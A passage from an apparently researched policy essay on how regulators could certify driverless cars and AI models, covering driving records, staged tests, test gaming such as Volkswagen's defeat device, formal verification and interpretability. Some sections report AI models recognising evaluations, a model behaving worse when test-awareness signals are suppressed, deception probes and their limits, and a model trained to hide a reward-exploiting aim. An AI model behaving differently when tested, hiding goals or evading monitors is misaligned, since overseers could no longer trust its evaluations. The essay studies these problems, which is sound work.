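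Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish safety before release, and recommended pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence arrives. A regulator could allow 100 cars in one district, then 1,000 if the injury record is good, then a whole city. This limits the harm from a mistake, but the regulator still needs some other reason to believe that the first 100 cars are safe enough.

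How much a driving record shows about safety also depends on what was known about the car beforehand. A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises Kalra and Paddock for treating a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. It instead considers how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose that a new fleet is either as deadly as human drivers or ten times safer, and that it drives 100 million miles without a death. An assessor who began with even odds should still see about a 29 percent chance that the fleet is as deadly as human drivers. An assessor who had good engineering evidence, and began by putting that chance at 10 percent, can lower it to about 4 percent. The record also becomes weaker evidence when the maker changes the software, because an earlier version drove some of the miles.

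Rare disasters are even harder to rule out from a record of results. The formula for *n* assumes that deaths occur independently, as they mostly do among human drivers, but cars that share software can all fail at the same time. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a faulty update, an overloaded phone network and a power cut that disables traffic signals. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some of them blocking junctions, and the company suspended its service.

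An invented example shows how badly an average can mislead. Suppose a fleet never has an ordinary fatal crash but has a flaw that, once every billion miles on average, makes many cars fail together and kills 100 people. Its long-run death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate. The chance that the flaw would not yet have appeared in 271 million miles is e^(−0.271), or 76 percent, so the fleet would probably have a perfect record today and look far safer than human drivers.

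More driving helps only if the extra miles include the conditions that trigger the failure. A strong earthquake might cut power, phone coverage and several bridges at once while thousands of driverless cars are on the road. Evidence of how the fleet would cope depends on how many strong earthquakes it has been through, and a billion miles on ordinary days would include none.

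## Can a staged test certify behaviour?

A staged test can take place before a product carries any passengers, when it has no track record. The tester can also create an emergency that a fleet might meet only once in a million miles. But the certifier has to judge from a few days on a test track how the product will behave for years on the road.

### How a test supports a conclusion

In a performance test, the tester fixes the conditions, measures the response and compares it with a limit. In one American crash test, a car with belted dummies hits a rigid wall at up to 56 km/h. The car fails if the impact compresses the chest of a dummy the size of an average man by more than 63 mm.

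A pass shows directly only that one car protected one set of dummies. To draw conclusions about other crashes, the certifier needs a reason to expect similar results in them, and physics supplies much of that reason. The energy that the crash has to absorb is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is the car's mass and *v* its speed. A car at 40 km/h has 51 percent of the energy it has at 56 km/h, so a structure that copes with the faster crash should cope with the slower one. A single test can therefore stand for a whole range of speeds.

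This reasoning has limits even for crash tests. Early air bags killed some people who sat close to the steering wheel, mostly in slow crashes that they would probably have survived without an air bag. The formula also deals only with energy. It does not predict what happens when one corner of a car hits a wall, because the force then travels through different parts of the structure.

Physics can predict only part of how automatic braking performs. Once the brakes are on, the stopping distance can be calculated from speed and grip. But the car must also recognise the pedestrian in time, using software trained on examples, and no formula ranks pedestrians by how hard they are to recognise. The woman whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the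 impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. A test with an ordinary walking mannequin might well have missed that fault.

### Does a test need a theory?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments cannot make AI safe by testing it as they test cars. Its first premise is that a test needs a causal theory linking its result to later performance. It cites Newton's second law as the theory for crash tests, and the relation between a patient's weight and the right dose as the theory for drug trials.

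The second premise is that deep learning, the method behind current AI models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit patterns in the data, and nobody knows which features of an input the outputs depend on. A regulator therefore cannot tell which test cases are representative. Good results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, do not show how the model will handle a new question.

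They illustrate this with a chatbot inside a children's toy. A regulator tries six requests, and the toy refuses the three dangerous ones and answers the three harmless ones. But only the dangerous requests contain the word "help", so the toy could pass by refusing anything with that word in it. It would then answer a request for bomb-making instructions that didn't use the word. Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Some models that answer questions about pictures said yes to every question containing the words "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed.

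The argument holds against small, hand-picked tests, but its first premise is too strong. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without agreeing on how it works. Trials could still show that it works because they compared similar groups of patients with and without the drug.

Random sampling can also support a conclusion about a chatbot, even if the tester does not know what it has learned. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from everything children say to the toy and finds no dangerous answer. By the calculation used earlier for miles without a death, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the toy gives dangerous answers to fewer than one request in 1,000.

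Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate this reply. They answer that developers keep modifying a model until it passes, so that it ends up fitting quirks of the test. Luck adds to the problem. If an inadequate version has a chance *q* of passing, and a developer submits *k* such versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. A tester can draw fresh questions for each attempt, so that the developer can't learn them, and require a longer test after each failure, so that a lucky pass is less likely.

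Random sampling only shows how the toy handles requests like those in the sample, so it is weak evidence of how the toy would respond to a teenager deliberately trying to trick it. If children make a million requests a day, even a failure rate just below one in 1,000 could mean nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day. There are also no real requests to sample before the toy goes on sale.

Stanovsky and colleagues recommend that a person oversee every decision in uses where a malfunction would be too serious, however well the model does in tests. A regulator that put driving in this category would ban driverless taxis, despite Waymo's good injury record. That record comes from hundreds of millions of miles on real streets, so it isn't evidence that a staged test can certify behaviour. A certifier using a test track has neither a random sample of real driving nor a theory to replace one, so the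 choice of scenarios has to make up for the lack of both.

### NHTSA's plan to test driving skills

NHTSA intends to write the first federal safety standards for how automated cars drive. It announced the start of the work on 10 March 2026 and expects to produce one or more standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

According to an outline in the government's agenda of planned rules, NHTSA expects to identify behavioural competencies and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would take account of where and how the software is meant to drive, so a taxi service confined to Phoenix might not have to show that it can handle snow. For each competency, NHTSA would also choose measures to predict safety and track it afterwards. These measures are the most promising part of the plan because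 they would let the agency check whether cars that do well in the tests also do well on the road.

Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg in an interview reprinted by Claims Journal that he wants a maker to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Self-certification and the legal requirement for objective tests both support that aim, but certainty is much easier to provide for a mirror than for learned behaviour.

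The plan has political support. *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, a US Department of Transportation press release of 3 September 2026, lists competency standards under safety, the first of the strategy's four objectives. The strategy covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and doesn't itself change any rules, according to Lockridge (2026) in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*.

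The timetable already looks doubtful. NHTSA planned to publish a request for comments, the first formal step, in October 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December. Morrison hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The law firm Sidley thinks that even a proposed rule is far off and that the standards may not be finished under this administration.

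NHTSA is also paying for a three-year research project. It announced the start of the project on 30 July, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the project as a $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE that is meant to support a national performance standard in place of differing state rules. If the project takes the full three years, it will end about six months after Trump's term does. NHTSA took nearly nine years to permit adaptive headlights, which are far simpler than driving.

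Some of the groundwork exists. An NHTSA research report reviewed the competencies that others had proposed and picked five example scenarios to study in detail. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (2021), from an industry consortium, shows carmakers how to link each competency to key scenarios in the conditions where their cars will operate.

Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls for scenarios that cover most of the traffic situations a car should handle. Owens, who has moved from NHTSA to Nuro, also wants companies to share data about unusual scenes, so that each can learn from what the others' cars encounter. Sharing would probably make every company's cars safer, but it would also make those scenes less useful as tests, because every company could train its software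 on them.

A federal standard with an easy test could be worse than none, because federal standards override state standards on the same aspect of performance, even stricter ones.

### Stopping for a school bus

Stopping for a school bus should be one of the easier skills to test, because the law describes the correct behaviour fairly exactly. The driver must stop while the bus is letting children on or off and wait until it has finished. The test also needs scenarios in which the car should keep going, because otherwise a car that stopped for every large yellow vehicle would pass.

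| The bus | The car being tested | Correct response in most states |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights flashing, stop arm out | Behind the bus | Stop and wait |
| Red lights flashing, stop arm out | Oncoming, no median | Stop and wait |
| Red lights flashing, stop arm out | Oncoming, beyond a median | Continue with care |
| Yellow lights flashing | Behind the bus | Slow down and prepare to stop |
| Parked, no lights | Behind the bus | Pass with care |

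The tester then has to decide how far away the car should be when the red lights come on. A car that travels at speed *v*, responds after *t* seconds and brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It has plenty of room if the bus's lights come on when it is 60 metres away. At 20 metres, it could barely stop before the bus even with full braking, so a failure would reveal little about how well it drives.

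Instruments can record whether the car stopped, how far it was from the school bus, and whether it moved off before the bus's lights went out. The test should count as objective because it doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion. Policymakers would have to choose the required distance. Ohio tells drivers to stop at least 10 feet (3 metres) from the bus and Wisconsin at least 20 feet (6 metres), so a national test would have to use the longer distance or vary the limit by state.

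The pass mark is the hardest part. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car fails at fewer than one bus in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes a run, that is 500 hours on the track for a single skill. Simulated runs are much faster, but someone has to show that the simulator matches the road.

By a rough calculation, a shorter test would probably miss a rare failure. If 200 Waymo cars in Austin each met one stopped school bus a day for 70 school days, the roughly 20 violations recorded there in autumn 2025 would amount to one failure in 700 encounters. If the failures were random, a car with that rate would have a 97 percent chance of passing a test that required 20 clean runs, and a 65 percent chance of passing one that required 300.

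The failures may not have been random, however. If the software failed in only one situation, a test that reproduced that situation would expose the fault within a few runs, while thousands of runs in other situations would miss it. The choice of scenarios can therefore matter more than the number of runs, and failures on the road are a good source of new scenarios. Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in 2026, and suspended freeway trips, after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA could now add a construction zone to its tests, but it might not have thought to do so before these failures.

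### Staging an emergency for a cautious car

Emergencies are harder to stage for a car that chooses its own speed, because it may avoid them. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes what happened when the company put its car through European and American tests for driver-assistance systems.

In one test, a child mannequin comes out from behind parked cars and crosses the path of a car travelling at a set speed. Waymo's car detected the mannequin before it went behind the parked cars, and had slowed down by the time the mannequin came out. The car also slowed because vehicles stood beside its lane or its map showed a junction ahead. To produce the intended emergency, the engineers added two more parked vehicles, blocked the view underneath them, covered the road signs and removed part of a junction from the car's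 map. In another test, where a vehicle pulls into the lane ahead, they cut the gap from 7.5 metres to 3. The car avoided a collision in every run, with or without the changes.

Schnelle and colleagues conclude that the existing tests cannot be used unchanged on such a car, and they question whether adapting them is worthwhile. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion because outside ratings could embarrass it, and a perfect score in tests run by its own engineers is fairly weak evidence. Still, the difficulty is real, because a car with an edited map is not quite the same as the car that carries passengers.

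A better test would score only the outcome, so a car that slowed down early could pass. It would also need a limit on delay, because otherwise a car could pass the test by crawling past every parked van.

### Fitting the product to the test

Makers design for the tests they expect. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. Its older test at the same speed used 40 percent of the front, which loads more of the car's main structure. The first 11 cars in the new test were midsize luxury models with good ratings in the old one. In the new test, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor.

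By 2016, 13 carmakers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS next crashed seven small sport utility vehicles on the passenger's side, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating. Three others were acceptable, two were marginal and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed 33 centimetres further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

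A car's structure can differ from one side to the other, and the test had rewarded makers for strengthening only the driver's side. Drivers of the redesigned cars did gain protection, and the makers committed no fraud, but the rating had become a poor guide to the safety of front passengers. IIHS began rating passenger protection separately in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating.

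Volkswagen went much further and sold diesel cars that behaved differently during a test. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

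The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted evidence to show European regulators. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had passed in a Californian laboratory, but in 2014 the researchers reported that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

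Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator retested the cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. It had put the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Driving software could detect a test more easily than Volkswagen's engine software did, because it always tracks its location and could check whether that matches a known test track. No evidence suggests that any driverless-car company has exploited this, but a certifier shouldn't rely on a test that would be so easy to cheat.

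### Hidden scenarios and checks in use

Keeping the scenarios secret would prevent makers from designing for them, but American makers certify their cars before NHTSA tests them, so they need to know what the test requires. A regulator could publish the full range of scenarios and keep only the selection secret. For the school bus, a standard could list the speeds, distances, road layouts and lighting, with the share of runs for each, and the tester could draw 300 runs at random. The maker could run its own random draws beforehand.

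If the standard allows three failures in those 300 runs, a car that fails at three buses in 1,000 will pass about 99 percent of the time, one that fails at one in 100 will pass about 65 percent of the time, and one that fails at three in 100 will pass only about 2 percent of the time. A maker can therefore come close to the certainty that Morrison wants, but only by building a car well above the standard. It is unclear whether a court would accept a randomly drawn test as objective.

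Random selection also covers only the situations that the standard lists, and software could still recognise the track or the foam dummies.

The European Union had been preparing a road test since 2011, before the Volkswagen case became public. From 2017 it required new types of car to pass the test, which uses portable instruments and has no fixed route. Traffic, hills and weather vary between trips, so the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A less predictable test is harder to game, but it needs a wider tolerance, which allows some dirtier cars to pass.

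Checking cars in everyday use avoids the problem of software recognising a test, because the software is doing its normal work. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems between June and December 2025. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

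Crash reports do not include a car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the buses. A standard could require companies to count their cars' encounters with stopped buses and report every failure, and NHTSA could check those reports against bus cameras in a few cities. If cars failed far more often on the road than on the track, the agency would know the test was flawed before it knew whether the scenarios were unrepresentative or the software had recognised the test.

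### Benchmarks for AI models

A model can score high on an AI benchmark and still behave unreliably. Two models might each answer 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but the first always fails on the same 2 percent, while the second has a 2 percent chance of failing each time it answers any question. If a tester asks every question ten times in different words, the first model answers 98 percent of the questions correctly all ten times, and the second does so for only about 82 percent (0.98¹⁰).

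A single try cannot distinguish these two models. Moving a crash barrier by a centimetre barely changes the result, whereas rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A certifier should therefore base the pass mark on consistent success across variants of a question, and choose those variants itself.

AI models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mix of test material and real conversations and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so today's best can probably do better.

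A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though not necessarily. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some cases when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. A model can learn what tests look like from its training data, so its behaviour can differ in tests without anyone writing a defeat device. An investigator may therefore find no code written to cause the difference and no engineer who intended it.

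Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, with the users' permission. They can also look for the same failures in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with exhaust gases. That works well for failures that are easy to count, such as computer code that doesn't run, but less well for bad medical advice, because the harm occurs after the conversation and the developer may never hear of it.

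## Can a certifier judge what is inside the system?

A staged test shows how a product behaves while somebody is testing it. A certifier who could also look inside the product might be able to infer how it would behave in situations nobody staged. NHTSA already does this on a small scale when it accepts diagrams of a stability control system's hardware and logic as evidence that the system limits understeer.

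For evidence about a system's internals, a certifier can require a particular architecture, such as two independent sets of sensors or an emergency stop that works without the main computer. It can also ask for a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification, or inspect what a trained network has learned.

### Redundant parts

Car brakes show that a rule about architecture can be easy to check. American cars have had divided brake systems since the late 1960s, so one leak does not disable the brakes on all four wheels. Under FMVSS 135, the tester disables one circuit and brakes from 100 km/h. The car must stop within 168 metres, compared with 70 metres when everything works.

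In theory, redundant sensors also reduce the amount of evidence a maker needs. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their rough figure for human drivers. They estimate that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. To reduce that distance, the three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object.

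If each subsystem dangerously misses an object in one hour out of 32,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss an object in the same hour about once in a billion hours, because (1 ÷ 32,000)² is roughly 10⁻⁹. Showing that one subsystem is this good takes about three times 32,000 hours of recorded driving without a dangerous miss. That is some 95,000 hours, close to the paper's own estimate of around 100,000.

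The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If 1 percent of each subsystem's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, such as fog or an error in a shared map, they will fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times the target rate. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation computers running the same software. The same number overflowed in both, the backup failed just before the main unit, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. An inspector who checked only that the rocket had the required two computers would not have found the fault they shared.

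An independent emergency stop has a different weakness. Cutting the power makes most factory machines safe, but a car may stop on a railway crossing or on top of somebody. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as a safety response and dragged her about six metres. A certifier therefore has to check whether a car has a fallback and what information that fallback relies on.

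### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. The car could still be in a crash, because a car hemmed in by traffic cannot escape if another car swerves into it.

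The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*₂² ÷ 2*B*.

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the following car and *v*₂ the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car ahead brakes at *B* at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

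Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The following car needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 metres to stop, and the car ahead needs 25. The minimum gap is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving, which is the gap many driving instructors teach.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the following car must brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves theorems about this rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. Approaching cars must both brake. With the values above, each needs 65 metres, so they must start braking when they are at least 131 metres apart.

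The proof guarantees safety only if the numbers used in it are correct. If the road is wet and the following car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, a gap of 40 metres is too short, and in the worst case the car hits the stationary car ahead at about 38 km/h. The formula also takes the position and speed of the other car as given, so a car can still crash if its software fails to recognise a lorry, even though the theorem remains true. RSS rules out all crashes only if everyone on the road follows it, a condition that *Vision Zero* (2019) repeats for a version meant to assist human drivers.

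Someone also has to choose the numbers, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help choose them. Raising *b* from 4 to 6 shortens the gap in the example from 40 metres to 22. For cars five metres long, that raises a lane's capacity from about 1,590 cars an hour to 2,670, but a car that cannot brake that hard loses its guarantee.

The engineering body IEEE addressed part of this problem in its standard 2846, published in 2022. The working group's chair was an engineer at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. The standard lists what a safety model must assume about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not set the values for these assumptions or require anyone to use RSS. A maker can follow IEEE 2846 and still choose optimistic values, so a certificate of compliance would mean little unless it also stated the values used.

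*A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (Vincent, 2021) lists the draft of IEEE 2846 among performance standards. Vincent, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, wrote the paper for a campaign group with Intel's support. The classification makes sense for a rule like RSS, because an inspector can measure following distance from outside the car, so a regulator could enforce a minimum gap without examining the software. Access to the software would help the regulator find out whether the car keeps that gap in situations the inspector never sees.

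### Proving things about code

A test runs a program on some inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about all of them. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would take 585 years. The proof is derived from the code instead, much as we can use algebra to show that (*x* + 1)² equals *x*² + 2*x* + 1 for every number without trying each one.

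In model checking, a tool explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If any state breaks the requirement, the tool produces the sequence of steps that leads to it. In theorem proving, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small, trusted program checks every step.

Such proofs used to require a great deal of expert work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recall that experts took years to prove that the core of the seL4 operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, matches its specification. AI has reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

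The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that no input under 64 megabytes could make such a test crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check. It succeeded for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, as the Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

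These results are strong, but they cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests exercise, running one task at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a complete x86 program (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer, and ruling that out requires an exact description of the right answer. One exists for zlib, a common compression format, and Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to it.

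A carmaker could use the same methods on the conventional software in a car, such as the code that passes a braking command to the wheels. A proof that this code never crashes would be useful. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car whose hardware and software work without error can still crash if its driving decisions are bad.

### Why "drives safely" is hard to specify

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing an autonomous system into layers so that a certifier can examine each layer with methods suited to it.

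| Layer | What it does in a car | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Holds the lane and the speed | Testing, and proofs about the control equations |
| Rules | Follows traffic law | Model checking against a formal version of the law |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules don't fit, as when an obstacle blocks the lane | Early research on verifying priorities between outcomes |

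The division is useful because it separates questions that have clear answers from those that don't. Researchers have verified the decision-making part of a software pilot against some of the rules of the air. Fisher and colleagues suggest finding further requirements by starting with what human licences test and adding what examiners take for granted. For example, no rule tells a human pilot to notice that a wing has come off, but the requirements for a software pilot must include this.

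They also considered existing techniques and regulations sufficient for the two lower layers of a self-driving car. That was too optimistic, because trained networks now perform many of the tasks in those layers. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for AI systems this complex.

Even with unlimited computing power, a prover needs a statement to prove. Wayne (2026) makes this point about a popular language for specifying systems in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. For traffic lights, "at most one light is green" is easy to write down, but a junction where every light stays red for ever also satisfies it. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example of an air traffic system that prevents all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They propose specifying a minimum level of service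 as well. For a car, that means deciding how much risk is acceptable for how much progress, which is a political choice and can't be settled by proof.

Another obstacle is that a specification such as "never hit a pedestrian" can't be defined exactly in terms of the software's inputs. The software receives millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Engineers train networks on examples because they lack such a definition.

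Proofs about networks do work when the inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The inputs were quantities such as the distance, angle and speed of another aircraft. They could therefore prove, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, directly ahead and approaching.

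For a language model, "does no harm" is even vaguer. The same explanation of how a lock works can help a tenant who has lost a key or a burglar, so whether it does harm depends on what the reader does next. A developer can prove that the software around a model never sends a payment above a set limit without approval, because a payment has an amount, but cannot prove in the same way that the model never gives bad advice.

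When AI writes the specification as well as the proof, errors become easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool's formal version defined *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement was true whatever its conclusion, and a proof of it would pass every check. A certifier can have a computer check 180 million lines of proof, but people still have to read the specification closely.

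### Looking inside a trained network

Interpretability research tries to work out what the calculations inside a trained network represent.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the model was asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A certifier therefore can't rely on a model's own account of its reasoning. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

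A probe is a simpler tool that covers more cases but explains less. It is a small formula that scores a model's internal activity for one feature, such as deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested probes on the model Llama 3.3 70B. With the alarm threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary, harmless responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests. The team still considered it inadequate as a robust defence.

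Arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose a model gives a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of these but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if a second, more careful check follows each alarm. The error rates were also measured on staged deception, because researchers have to know when a model is deceiving to score the probe. A model that deceived in some other way might produce a different internal pattern.

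Probes can also stop working when the inputs change. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that existing probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks performed badly when the inputs became much longer. New designs handled length better, but the probes also needed varied training examples to work across different kinds of conversation. Like test-track results, a probe's results apply only to the conditions tested.

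A probe also measures what a model is doing at that moment, so it can warn an operator during use, but it does not predict how the model will respond next month to a request nobody has thought of. A search that finds no dangerous mechanism does not show that none exists, especially if the method explains only a quarter of the cases.

Internal access can nevertheless help an auditor find faults. In another experiment in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams looked for anything worrying without knowing what was there. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the training data helped a great deal, so the success wasn't due to interpretability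 alone. But the result is a good reason to let certifiers do more than talk to the model.

Internal records also help investigators after an accident. Uber's test car in Arizona kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and investigators could trace this because the car's software passed a readable label from one part to the next. Some newer systems use a single network from camera to steering and may not produce such labels.

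### Would rules about internals age?

A rule that names a technique would probably age at least as badly as the rule requiring mirrors. A regulator in 2018 might well have required lidar, a laser sensor that most driverless-car companies then relied on. Tesla's Cybercab uses cameras without lidar. Whether cameras are good enough is still disputed, but the rule would require lidar even if they became good enough.

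Interpretability techniques change faster than sensors. In 2024 many researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can name. By March 2025, a Google DeepMind team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, and had made them a lower priority. The sealed-beam headlamp was standard for 43 years, but a 2024 rule requiring analysis by sparse autoencoder would have looked dated within a year.

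A required property can last much longer. The idea that a car must still stop after one brake circuit fails has survived the change from drum brakes to discs and the arrival of electronic control. A regulator could apply it to driverless cars by switching off one sensor or computer at a time and checking that the car still stops safely. The maker could use any sensors it liked. A car with 30 such components would need 30 tests for single failures and another 435 to cover every pair.

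A single failure is harder to define in software. Two computers running the same neural network can both fail because of a flaw in that network, and two different networks may share a flaw from their training data. Regulators would have to keep updating what they count as a single failure, even if the wording of the rule never changed.

They would also have to decide how serious each failure is. FAA guidance from 1988 told aircraft designers that no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, but it was not held to that principle because Boeing had used its assumption about pilots to rate a malfunction as less than catastrophic.

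## Can a certifier judge how a system is developed and run?

A certifier can examine how a company looks for hazards, decides which ones matter and checks that its remedies work, rather than inspect only the finished product. Inspecting the finished MCAS software alone, for example, could not have revealed Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots.

### When process rules make sense

Firms plan, act on their plans and produce results, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses this division to explain what process rules are for. An equipment mandate governs how a firm acts, and a performance standard governs its results. A process rule governs planning by requiring the firm to look for hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, but it lets the firm decide what the plan contains.

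A performance standard is usually better if the regulator can measure results cheaply. Requiring a specific device works well if firms are alike and their technology is stable, because the same solution suits them all. Coglianese and Lazer recommend process rules mainly where firms vary and results are hard to measure.

Food processing is their clearest example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Regulators therefore turned to a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A juice maker, for example, might identify bacteria on fallen apples as a hazard and pasteurisation as the step that controls them. It then sets a minimum temperature, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do with a batch that falls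 short. It keeps records of all this for inspectors.

A robotaxi operator could treat a misaligned sensor in much the same way. It would set a limit on the misalignment, check each car before its shift and keep a car in the depot if its sensor exceeds the limit.

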